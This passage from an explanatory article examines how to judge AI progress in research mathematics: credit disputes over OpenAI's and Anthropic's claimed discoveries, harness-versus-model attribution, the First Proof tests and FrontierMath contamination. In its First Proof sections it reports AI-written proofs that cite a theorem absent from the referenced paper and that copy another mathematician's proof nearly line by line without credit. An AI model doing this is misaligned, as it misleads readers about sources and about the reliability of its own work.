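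OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the effort, and wrote that it later realized the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result, unlike theirs, involves no outside force. OpenAI recognized their priority on the Euler problem with a force. The parties still give different accounts of their private conversations, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

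The mathematician Andreas Thom shares Buckmaster's worry. He and a colleague in Dresden had spent months working on another problem in ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck, Thom asked whether those conversations had entered the training data, and whether OpenAI's system could access them while it worked on its proof. Sellke replied that this had not happened, but Thom now argues that the reply addressed only direct access.

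Even without any leaked drafts, the rumour was useful because it suggested that famous problems were within reach, much as Huang assured GPT-5.5 Pro in the prompt that a disproof existed. It probably didn't reveal the method, and perhaps not even the problem, since OpenAI started by trying all the open Millennium problems. A rumour also can't supply the construction, so it explains the timing of OpenAI's attempt much better than it explains the proof.

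The question about training data is harder to settle. The pair obtained their Euler result 13 days before OpenAI began training the new model, so the dates do not rule out that drafts reached it. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. Those could reveal whether people directed the model, but not what it had learned in training. To find that out, someone, ideally an auditor both sides trust, would have to search the training data for their drafts.

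### An enzyme system in the DNA of viruses

The same questions came up in biology two weeks later. On 23 September, Anthropic introduced its new laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) and wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of today's gene editing, as an unusual repeated sequence in the DNA of certain bacteria. The new system also includes a series of DNA repeats.

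*Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours looking at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study. The enzyme was already known, but Anthropic said that nobody had catalogued the repeating pattern around it. Some biologists objected that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed a post making this objection. The system's function was still unknown in early October.

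Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected more specifically that his team had already found the pattern and had shared its unpublished research with Claude. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt, 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026), but Mestre still stopped using Claude.

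The match is weak evidence that information leaked from one group to the other, because two groups that search DNA data for similar patterns may well find the same one. Anthropic's denial is also firmer than OpenAI's, because it covers training on the conversations as well as direct access to them. But Mestre's claim weakens the case that the agents did something people could not, since his team had apparently found the pattern first.

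His suspicion about human guidance would be easier to check. The important choices were which family of enzymes to search, what to count as an unusual pattern, and which 20 of the 3,500 candidates to keep. A dated log of the instructions would show whether Claude or the scientists made them. "High-level direction" could mean asking Claude to find something interesting, or asking it to look for repeats near reverse transcriptases, which would be a much easier task.

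### Dividing up a gain between model and harness

A controlled experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would choose several hundred open problems, switch off web access and write all the prompts in advance, so that neither new papers nor human help could favour one model. Then they would run both the old and the new model under two conditions, with a plain prompt and with a harness.

Every combination would need the same computing budget per problem. A model with a plain prompt often stops early, while a harness keeps it working. The researchers could therefore start fresh attempts from the plain prompt until the budget ran out, and count the problem as solved if Lean accepted any of the proofs. Otherwise they would credit the harness with gains that came from extra computing.

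Suppose that the experiment gave the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Share of problems solved (invented) | Plain prompt | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 15% |
| New model | 20% | 40% |

If the company had tested its old model with a plain prompt and its new one in a harness, it could have announced a gain of 35 percentage points, from 5 to 40 percent. In the table, the new model beats the old one by 15 points with a plain prompt and by 25 points in the harness. The change of model therefore accounts for 43 to 71 percent of the gain, depending on the comparison.

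The two figures differ because the harness adds 20 points with the new model and 10 with the old one. A common way to divide such a gain is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the two comparisons. That gives 20 points to the model and 15 to the harness, so the model gets 57 percent of the credit.

With 200 problems, the 20-point gain from the model would have a margin of error of about 5 points, small enough to show a real improvement. The new model's extra 10-point gain from the harness would have a margin of about 10 points, so it could easily be luck. Showing that one model uses a harness better takes many more problems than showing that it is better overall.

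Measuring the effect of test-time compute requires further runs at other budgets, like those OpenAI made on the unit distance problem. Suppose the company had also given its new model 100 times as much compute, and that in the harness this would raise the share of problems solved from 15 to 25 percent for the old model and from 40 to 55 percent for the new one. The announcement would then report a rise from 5 to 55 percent. But the new model would account for at most 30 of those 50 points, because it leads the old model by 30 points at the larger budget and by 25 at the original one.

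Models can be compared at equal computing power by giving each the same number of tokens or the same budget. Equal tokens favour a model that reasons concisely, while equal budgets favour a cheap one. Equal budgets are usually the better choice, since a user who saves money with a cheaper model can spend it on more attempts.

*Claude accelerates protein design* describes a similar test by Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets, and outside companies made and tested the proteins. When each model worked on all 15 targets in one session, 26.7 percent of Mythos Preview's designs succeeded, against 22.6 percent for Opus 4.8, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. The difference is modest, and someone who saw only Mythos Preview's result could not have known that Opus 4.8 did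 nearly as well.

The design works badly for a problem as expensive as Navier–Stokes. Ten attempts with each of the four combinations would cost around $100 million, and the published proof has made the problem useless as a test. The effect of human direction is also hard to test, because experts respond to what the model has just written. Researchers could give both models the same prewritten series of hints and record how many each needed. This would be cheaper than assigning a mathematician to each model for months, but it would miss much of what a good collaborator contributes.

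### Making good use of computing is an ability too

This way of dividing the credit may be unfair to the new model, because more computing helps only a model that can use it. A weak model given a day and a half will repeat itself or pile up mistakes, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when most of its extended attempts stalled. The Navier–Stokes agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and still arrived at a correct proof. If the model had been unable to tell good ideas from bad ones, running 10,000 agents might just have spread errors faster.

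That is a good reason to compare both models in the harness, where the new one leads by 25 points in the invented example, but not to credit the model with all 35 points. The old model would have solved 15 percent of the problems in the same harness, three times as many as without it, and nobody would have known this if the company had never run that test. Whether the new model makes better use of the harness depends on the measure. The harness adds more points to the new model's score, but it doubles that score and triples the old model's. Publishing all four scores would let readers judge for themselves.

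The harness should also suit the model. Engineers usually build a harness around their newest model, but an older model may do better with shorter tasks or more frequent checks. The fairest comparison gives each model the best harness anyone has found for it, at equal cost. In biology this may also mean rebuilding the databases. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* argues that a powerful model achieves little with data systems it cannot navigate reliably.

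The model and the harness are becoming harder to separate as models take over coordination. In August, Claude organized about 60 copies of itself with little more than encouragement from Jarred Sumner, so most of the credit for that organization should go to the model. For Navier–Stokes, people at OpenAI decided when to move the agents and what to tell them, so the credit for that part is theirs. OpenAI also provided the several million dollars, and a mathematician using the same model on a university budget should expect much less from it.

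## The First Proof tests of successive models on unpublished problems

In early 2026, eleven mathematicians started First Proof, a series of tests meant to control or record how much a model's results depend on earlier papers, human help and computing power. One of them, Daniel Spielman of Yale, told Scientific American that people at the companies selling language models wrote almost all the papers about using them, which came across as "a bit of an advertisement". The organisers ran batches of ten problems in February, June and October 2026.

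### Problems with an unpublished answer

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from mathematicians who have met them in their own research and solved them, but have not yet put the answers online or presented them in talks. Most questions in the first batch were lemmas, small theorems proved on the way to a larger result. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The organisers published the questions and encrypted proofs on 5 February, and released the key eight days later.

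A model can't recall an unpublished solution, so a correct answer is evidence that it can do more than search. But the problems are much easier than famous open ones, because each is certain to have a short proof. An open problem might need 500 pages, or ideas that nobody will have for another century. The organisers also told the models in the prompts that each question had an answer, but not what it was, so on a yes-or-no question a model still had to decide which side to prove.

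GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten First Proof problems in October, while a pre-release version solved only two of the 68 open problems in the main run of *FrontierMath Erdős*. Part of that gap arose because the Erdős test required a complete Lean proof, but most of it is probably because the Erdős problems are harder.

Abouzaid and colleagues also point out that they test only the last stage of research. Before the model gets a question, a mathematician has decided that it is worth asking and found the right concepts for stating it.

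### February: two correct answers, or at least five

Just before the launch, the organisers gave the ten questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, using one prompt that allowed web searches and another that discouraged them. The contributors then commented on the best answer to their own question. Only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were essentially correct.

Earlier literature may have helped with questions 9 and 10. Question 9 extends a theorem that its contributor, Joe Kileel, had published with two colleagues in 2024. Tamara Kolda found that the answer to question 10 gave a faster method than her own, then traced its main idea to a paper already online. Earlier work was less useful on question 1. Martin Hairer had once posted a very short sketch of a proof on his website, and ChatGPT cited it as though it were a detailed proof, without filling in the gaps.

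Several wrong answers solved an easier problem. Question 2 required a single function that works in every case, but some answers constructed a different function for each case. Daniel Litt, who was not involved in the test, said he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models (Howlett, 2026, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

Anyone could try the problems during the week before the answers came out, and the organisers did not check how entrants worked. OpenAI used an internal model that it was still training. The company first thought six of its answers were probably correct, but withdrew its claim for problem 2 after reading the official commentary. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists at least five answers as probably correct, those for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

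First Proof's rules prohibited human mathematical help, but OpenAI's staff gave some. They suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful, asked the model to expand proofs after experts commented, and sometimes chose the best of a few attempts. If a model solves each problem on 25 percent of attempts, letting an expert pick the best of three raises its average from 2.5 correct answers in ten to about 5.8.

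James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said the model improved over the week, solving problems 9 and 10 at first and at least three more as its training continued. This compares earlier and later versions of a model on the same problems, but the later versions also had more attempts behind them, and people could pass on what had looked promising in the earlier ones. It's unclear from his account how much of the improvement came from training rather than this extra help.

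On 20 February, OpenAI added example prompts designed to replace its staff's interventions. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers believed this simple prompting would produce similar results without people, but had tested it on only one of the proofs.

Contamination could explain even that one success. The contributors' solutions and OpenAI's own proofs had been public for a week, so a model with web access could have found either. The model is less likely to have seen them in training, because a week is a short time for new pages to enter the training data, though this model was still in training. A clean rerun would need a version saved before 13 February, with web access turned off. Even then, the prompts would contain lessons from the first attempts, and one success on a problem the model had probably solved before would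 be weak evidence about the other nine.

### June: four systems and thirty referees

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help, and could use only publicly available models, which excluded the companies' internal ones. Kevin Barreto told Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that he would have liked to see the internal models tested too, to find out where the frontier actually was.

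Thirty referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each answer to at least two specialists. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees were unsure whether a mathematical gap was minor, the organisers asked them whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the fix.

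| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing answer. The contributors had recorded in advance how hard they had found their own problems, but their estimates were a poor guide to which ones the systems could solve. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four or five months on the work that led to problem 6, yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Larry Guth had solved problem 4 in about two weeks, working a third of the time, but no system came close to solving it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested to Castelvecchi that the unsolved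 problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

### What the referees objected to

A common complaint was that the answers explained routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the difficult one. On problem 8, ChatGPT wrote at length about easy material, then covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. On problem 4, it quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement Guth had asked it to prove, and attributed it to one of his earlier papers, which contains no such theorem.

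Such mistakes take time to find. One wrong proof on problem 5 relied on a cited result being true everywhere, but the result holds only almost everywhere, meaning that there may be negligible exceptions. The referees thought a non-specialist would struggle to find the error. Of the 39 answers they read, 17 passed, three needed major revisions and 19 failed outright. Mohammed Abouzaid, another organiser, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

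Even correct answers often failed to credit earlier work. Problem 2 is a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently settled. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, in places line by line and with the same labels. Two didn't cite his paper, and the third cited it only as background. The referees passed all three solutions because the organisers had told them not to fail correct mathematics over citations, but they noted that a journal would probably have rejected a person's paper for this.

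But the systems did more than copy. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, took a different route from the contributors' solution and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. The contributors had needed four to five weeks and a team with the right mix of expertise to solve it.

### What the harnesses added

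ProofCouncil, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system all relied mainly on the same model, so the June results also allow a comparison between a harness and a plain prompt. In *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticizes it until both accept it. A new critic that has not seen the earlier drafts must then approve the result. The copy writing the proof can also consult a council of three models or have another agent run calculations.

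The fresh critic was useful on problem 10, where it rejected all seven drafts that the regular critic approved. But a critic approved the answer to problem 8, which the referees rejected because it relied on an unproved claim.

Errors in OpenAI's service prevented ProofCouncil from answering problem 6. Of the other nine problems, ProofCouncil passed six and the plain model passed four. ProofCouncil cost about $350 a problem, and the plain model about $12. The difference in passes comes entirely from problems 3 and 5, which only ProofCouncil passed. If the two systems were equally likely to come out ahead on each of those, ProofCouncil would come out ahead on both one time in four.

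Problem 3 is also a debatable pass. One kilogram is divided among several coins, each of which lands heads with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the coins showing heads will weigh at least p kilograms with probability at least p. The contributors could prove that this holds for every p up to 10^−46, and suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for fractions such as 1/3, 1/4 and 2/7, and showed that it fails for all values above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. Both answers are partial. ProofCouncil's own critic rejected the proof at every stage, but all three referees recommended only minor revisions because the mathematics was correct and partly new. A stricter rule about partial answers would have left ProofCouncil with five passes.

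The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as the plain model, at 41 times the cost. Adding a harness therefore doesn't guarantee a better score, and ProofCouncil's gain may be due to its particular design or to luck.

### October: five systems

The third batch allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. The organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem unanswered when they had no good solution. If a blank counts as zero, a wrong answer as −1 and a correct one as 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above half.

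First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the entrants, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives their scores.

| System | Main model or models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, plain prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
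| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Siege left five of the ten problems blank and got three of the other five right. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

First Proof (2026) reports that the plain GPT-6 Astra run cost $36 and ProofCouncil cost $1,888. ProofCouncil solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra missed, and missed one that GPT-6 Astra solved, so the extra $1,852 bought a net gain of two problems. That gain can't be attributed to the harness alone, because ProofCouncil also had access to GPT-6 Astra Pro and Claude Fable 5.1. MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than the plain model.

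Across June and October, ProofCouncil solved five problems that OpenAI's plain model missed and missed one that the plain model solved. This count leaves out the June problem that ProofCouncil couldn't answer. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least as uneven as five to one about 22 percent of the time, so these two tests don't establish that ProofCouncil is better, though it probably is.

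Humanize failed on every problem and cost about $2,000. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general tests. This evidence is fairly thin because it comes from one model in one team's harness. Momus did badly in June partly because of technical faults, and MerLean shows that a harness can do worse than the plain model.

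Referees still found the writing weak. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. Citations had improved substantially since June, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

Jiang and colleagues also report results for Ansatz, their own harness, that show why human referees are useful. By their count, Ansatz solved nine of the October problems and passed all ten from June, one of them with a partial result. A language model made those judgments, and no expert has graded the October proofs. In one experiment, the agents that wrote the proofs also reviewed them and rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A separate model re-examined 206 of the accepted submissions and rejected 20.

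### Whether the scores show a trend

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain models available to the public | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| ProofCouncil | Did not exist | 6 | 9 |
| Longest permitted human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who judged the answers | The contributors | Blind referees | Blind referees |

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's plain model each gave two more correct answers in October than in June. For ProofCouncil, that would mean seven correct answers in June, but the referees passed six. The higher figure may include problem 6, which the organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved without the technical errors.

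Ten problems are too few to measure such a rise. The plain models solved five of ten in June and seven of ten in October. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would split those 12 successes at least this unevenly about 65 percent of the time, because only a six-six split is more even. The rise is therefore no evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.5 Pro, though it is compatible with a large improvement. Seven successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

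The rise from two in February to ProofCouncil's nine in October is harder to attribute to luck, since equally good systems would produce a gap that wide about once in 180 times. But this compares plain models with a harness that cost $1,888 to run, and the problems and graders changed too. The fairer comparison is between plain models, which went from two to seven. Equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, which is suggestive but misses the usual 5 percent threshold. February's figure is also generous, since it counts the best answers from two models and more than one prompt.

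*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the June and October results into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The trend in scores calls for the same caution. The maximum length of the human proof rose from five pages to eight and then twelve. If longer proofs are harder to find, the later models faced a harder test, and the scores understate the improvement. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty, and a higher maximum doesn't necessarily mean that the proofs were longer on average.

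The fall in cost may be better evidence of progress than the scores are. OpenAI's plain model cost $117 in June and $36 in October, so the cost per solved problem fell from about $23 to $5. A company can cut its prices without improving its model, but a mathematician paying for answers benefits either way.

### How choosing the problems affects the comparison

Another complication in the June test is that contributors tried their candidate problems on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and several versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in late April, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers wanted problems that no standard approach or closely related paper would solve. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final test.

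Their score on that test is therefore zero by construction. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not among them, because the organisers could not use it under terms that prevented OpenAI from keeping the data. Its five passes do not establish an enormous leap over ordinary GPT-5.5, because the organisers had chosen problems on which GPT-5.5 failed and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had not yet been tried. Fisher's test would give a difference of five to zero only about a 3 percent probability of arising by chance, but that calculation does not account for how the problems were chosen.

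The effect is probably modest, because the organisers discarded only two candidates at this stage. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and a model's search found a paper from which the answer to the other followed quickly. Restoring both problems and counting them as solved by every model would give the pretested models 2 out of 12 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro 7 out of 12, and would raise the probability of so large a gap by chance from 3 to about 9 percent. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also had more time, averaging about 39 minutes on the nine problems for which the organisers have a record.

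February's score also depends on the choice of questions. The organisers tried about 20 on the models of the time, partly to find the limit of what the models could solve. A different ten from the same list might have given a score of one or four.

If organisers keep removing problems that current models can solve, the test gets harder as the models improve, and scores could stay flat even while the models got much better. First Proof scores have risen anyway, which makes a real improvement more likely than the significance tests alone suggest.

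Running an older model on the new problems would remove most of these difficulties, but none of the five October entrants was an unchanged system from June. Even if ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had also tried the October problems, ten problems could reveal only a large difference. GPT-6 Astra would have to solve at least six that the older model missed, and miss none that the older model solved, for the probability of such a result by luck to be below 5 percent. If each test used a different batch of problems, each batch would need about 90 to reliably detect a rise from 50 to 70 percent in the share solved.

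First Proof plans its next batch for the first half of January 2027 and will test open-weight and frontier systems separately. Adding ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would probably cost little more than the $117 it did in June, though it would also take up referees' time. Williams called the referees' work "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

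## What fixed benchmarks add and where they fail

First Proof sets new problems for every batch, so its scores can rise or fall because the problems changed. A fixed benchmark gives every model the same problems, so readers know how many each model tried and can compare its score with those of earlier models. A celebrated solution comes without a count of the problems tried or an earlier score for comparison. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such solutions as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* adds that nobody can tell when models first became able to prove these results until someone compares models on the same problems.

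That benchmark already allows one such comparison. GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four, each time for less than $300, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, failed its single attempt at each. Given one failure on each problem, the chance that both would be GPT-5.6 Sol's if the models were equally good is about 1 in 35 (1/7 × 1/5). The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the setup varied between attempts, but no comparison this good exists for the Riemann hypothesis.

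### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath has the longest record of any benchmark in advanced mathematics. Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI, and expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, also from Epoch AI, describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Tiers 1 to 3 now contain 295 problems and Tier 4 contains 43. All but 12 of these problems are private.

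A model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a whole number or an algebraic expression. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, and its reasoning isn't graded. Everything it reads and writes counts towards a limit of a million tokens, and after 660,000 it has to submit an answer.

This makes grading easy, but the score is only as accurate as the answer key. One public problem was worded incorrectly. Several models had been answering 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as written, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the whole benchmark with AI help and found errors in 42 percent of the problems. On 12 June it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

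### From below 2 percent to 98 percent

When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, every model scored below 2 percent, according to Digital Applied (2026). The later scores in this table are for Tier 4 only.

| Date | Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Corrected | About 75% |
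| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 98% |

The jump from 38 to 75 percent comes partly from the corrections. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, 19 needed correction or removal. If no model could score on those 19, a perfect model would have reached only 62 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent would mean it had solved about three-fifths of the sound problems.

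Errors can't explain most of the rise, though. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10 percent in early 2026. Even with the most generous allowance for faulty problems, its score would be below 17 percent. Claude Fable 5 reached 88 percent a few months later. Epoch AI ran both models in its standard harness. This is some of the strongest evidence that the advance is large, because the record includes the older model's failures.

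OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 40 of FrontierMath's 41 private Tier 4 problems, or 97.6 percent. The writer Benjamin Todd puts the best FrontierMath score by September at 94 percent. His figure probably refers to Tiers 1 to 3, where Claude Fable 5 had scored 87 percent. A single run on Tier 4 can't produce 94 percent, since 38 correct answers would make 92.7 percent and 39 would make 95.1.

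On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to distinguish the best models.

Claude Fable 5.1, for example, solved 36 of the 41 problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 40. The evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better is strongest if it solved the same 36 and four more. Even then, when two equally good models differ on four problems, there is a one in eight chance that one of them solves all four. And no future model can beat GPT-6 Astra by more than one problem on this benchmark, however much better it is.

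### Joining different tests on one scale

The usual remedy for saturation is a harder test, but old models may never have taken it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to compare models that took different tests, provided that enough other models took several of them. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, both on the same scale, and assume that

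score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 percent. As capability rises, the score follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 100 percent. The slope α is large if the questions on a test are about equally hard, and small if they range from easy to very hard.

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities in the next table. The three tests are invented, with difficulties of 1.6, 2.3 and 3.0 and a slope of 5.

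| Model | Capability | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 70% | 7% | 0.2% |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 97% | 48% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 99% | 85% | 15% |

The same 0.37 gap in capability between o1 and GPT-5 produces a difference of about 38 points on the medium test, 12 on the hard one and less than 3 on the easy one. Someone who looked only at the easy test would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

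Suppose a new model takes only the medium test and scores 95 percent. The formula puts it at 2.89, which is 0.59 above the test's difficulty, and predicts that it would score about 36 percent on the hard test. The new model is 0.24 ahead of GPT-5, which is roughly five months of progress, since the best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year.

Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities, looking for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would not change the fit, so they had to choose a zero point, and they used the difficulty of an easy test called WinoGrande.

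The method assumes that one number can describe a model. That works fairly well on average, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the same approach to newer models, and Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that its upward trend "continues unabated". The trend is good evidence that models are still improving in general, but a single number can't show how much of the improvement is in mathematics, and it can hide a gain limited to that subject.

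A test's difficulty is especially uncertain when nearly every model scores close to zero on it. Ho and colleagues think this causes their method to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

### Leaked problems and training aimed at the test

A rising score is less impressive if a company has trained its model on the problems. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, had access to all 290 private problems in the lower tiers of the original version and to the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI kept the rest to itself, so a model that had learned the answers OpenAI had should do better on the problems OpenAI had than on those it didn't.

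Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference is statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro had shown a similar pattern on Tier 4, where five of the eight problems it solved in two runs were among the 20 that OpenAI didn't have, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Anthropic didn't have OpenAI's access, yet Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent, so leaked answers are a poor explanation for the rise in scores.

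Contamination can also come from the published literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

ExploitBench, a computer security benchmark, shows how large the effect of contamination might be. It tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent. Because the models might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws of the previous three months. The scores fell to 39 and 5.5 percent, though the recent flaws may also have been harder. Contamination can make progress look smaller as well as larger, since GPT-6 Astra did only somewhat better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original test but succeeded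 seven times as often on the new one.

Keeping problems private doesn't prevent a company from training on similar ones. It could pay mathematicians to write thousands of questions in the style of FrontierMath, and its model would do better on the private problems too. The best reply is that FrontierMath covers most major branches of modern mathematics, so it would be hard to prepare for it without learning a lot of mathematics. That reply is fairly strong, but it leaves open whether the model has learned to do research or only to answer exam questions.

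A company can also adapt the harness. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. It scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. OpenAI says these changes don't specifically target the test, and a model that has to forget its earlier reasoning is arguably at an unfair disadvantage. But a reader who compared the 99.9 percent with another model's score in the standard harness would credit GPT-6 Astra with up to 37 points that came from the software.

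### Questions with short answers

FrontierMath can only include questions whose answers a computer can compare with a key. Much of mathematics consists of proving general statements, where the answer is often just "true" and the hard part is showing why. A model can sometimes find a numerical answer by calculating small cases and spotting a pattern, without being able to prove that the pattern continues.

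Claude Fable 5 solved 88 percent of the Tier 4 problems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83 percent, but neither solved any of the 68 Erdős problems. As with First Proof, the Lean requirement and the difficulty of open problems probably explain most of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol can solve some open problems, since it proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Still, the Tier 4 scores gave no indication that either model would fail on every Erdős problem.

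Short answers do take less work to grade. First Proof needed thirty referees to grade ten problems, while a program can grade hundreds of numerical answers in minutes. This let Epoch AI test one model after another, which is why dated scores exist for so many older models.

### Benchmarks made of unsolved problems

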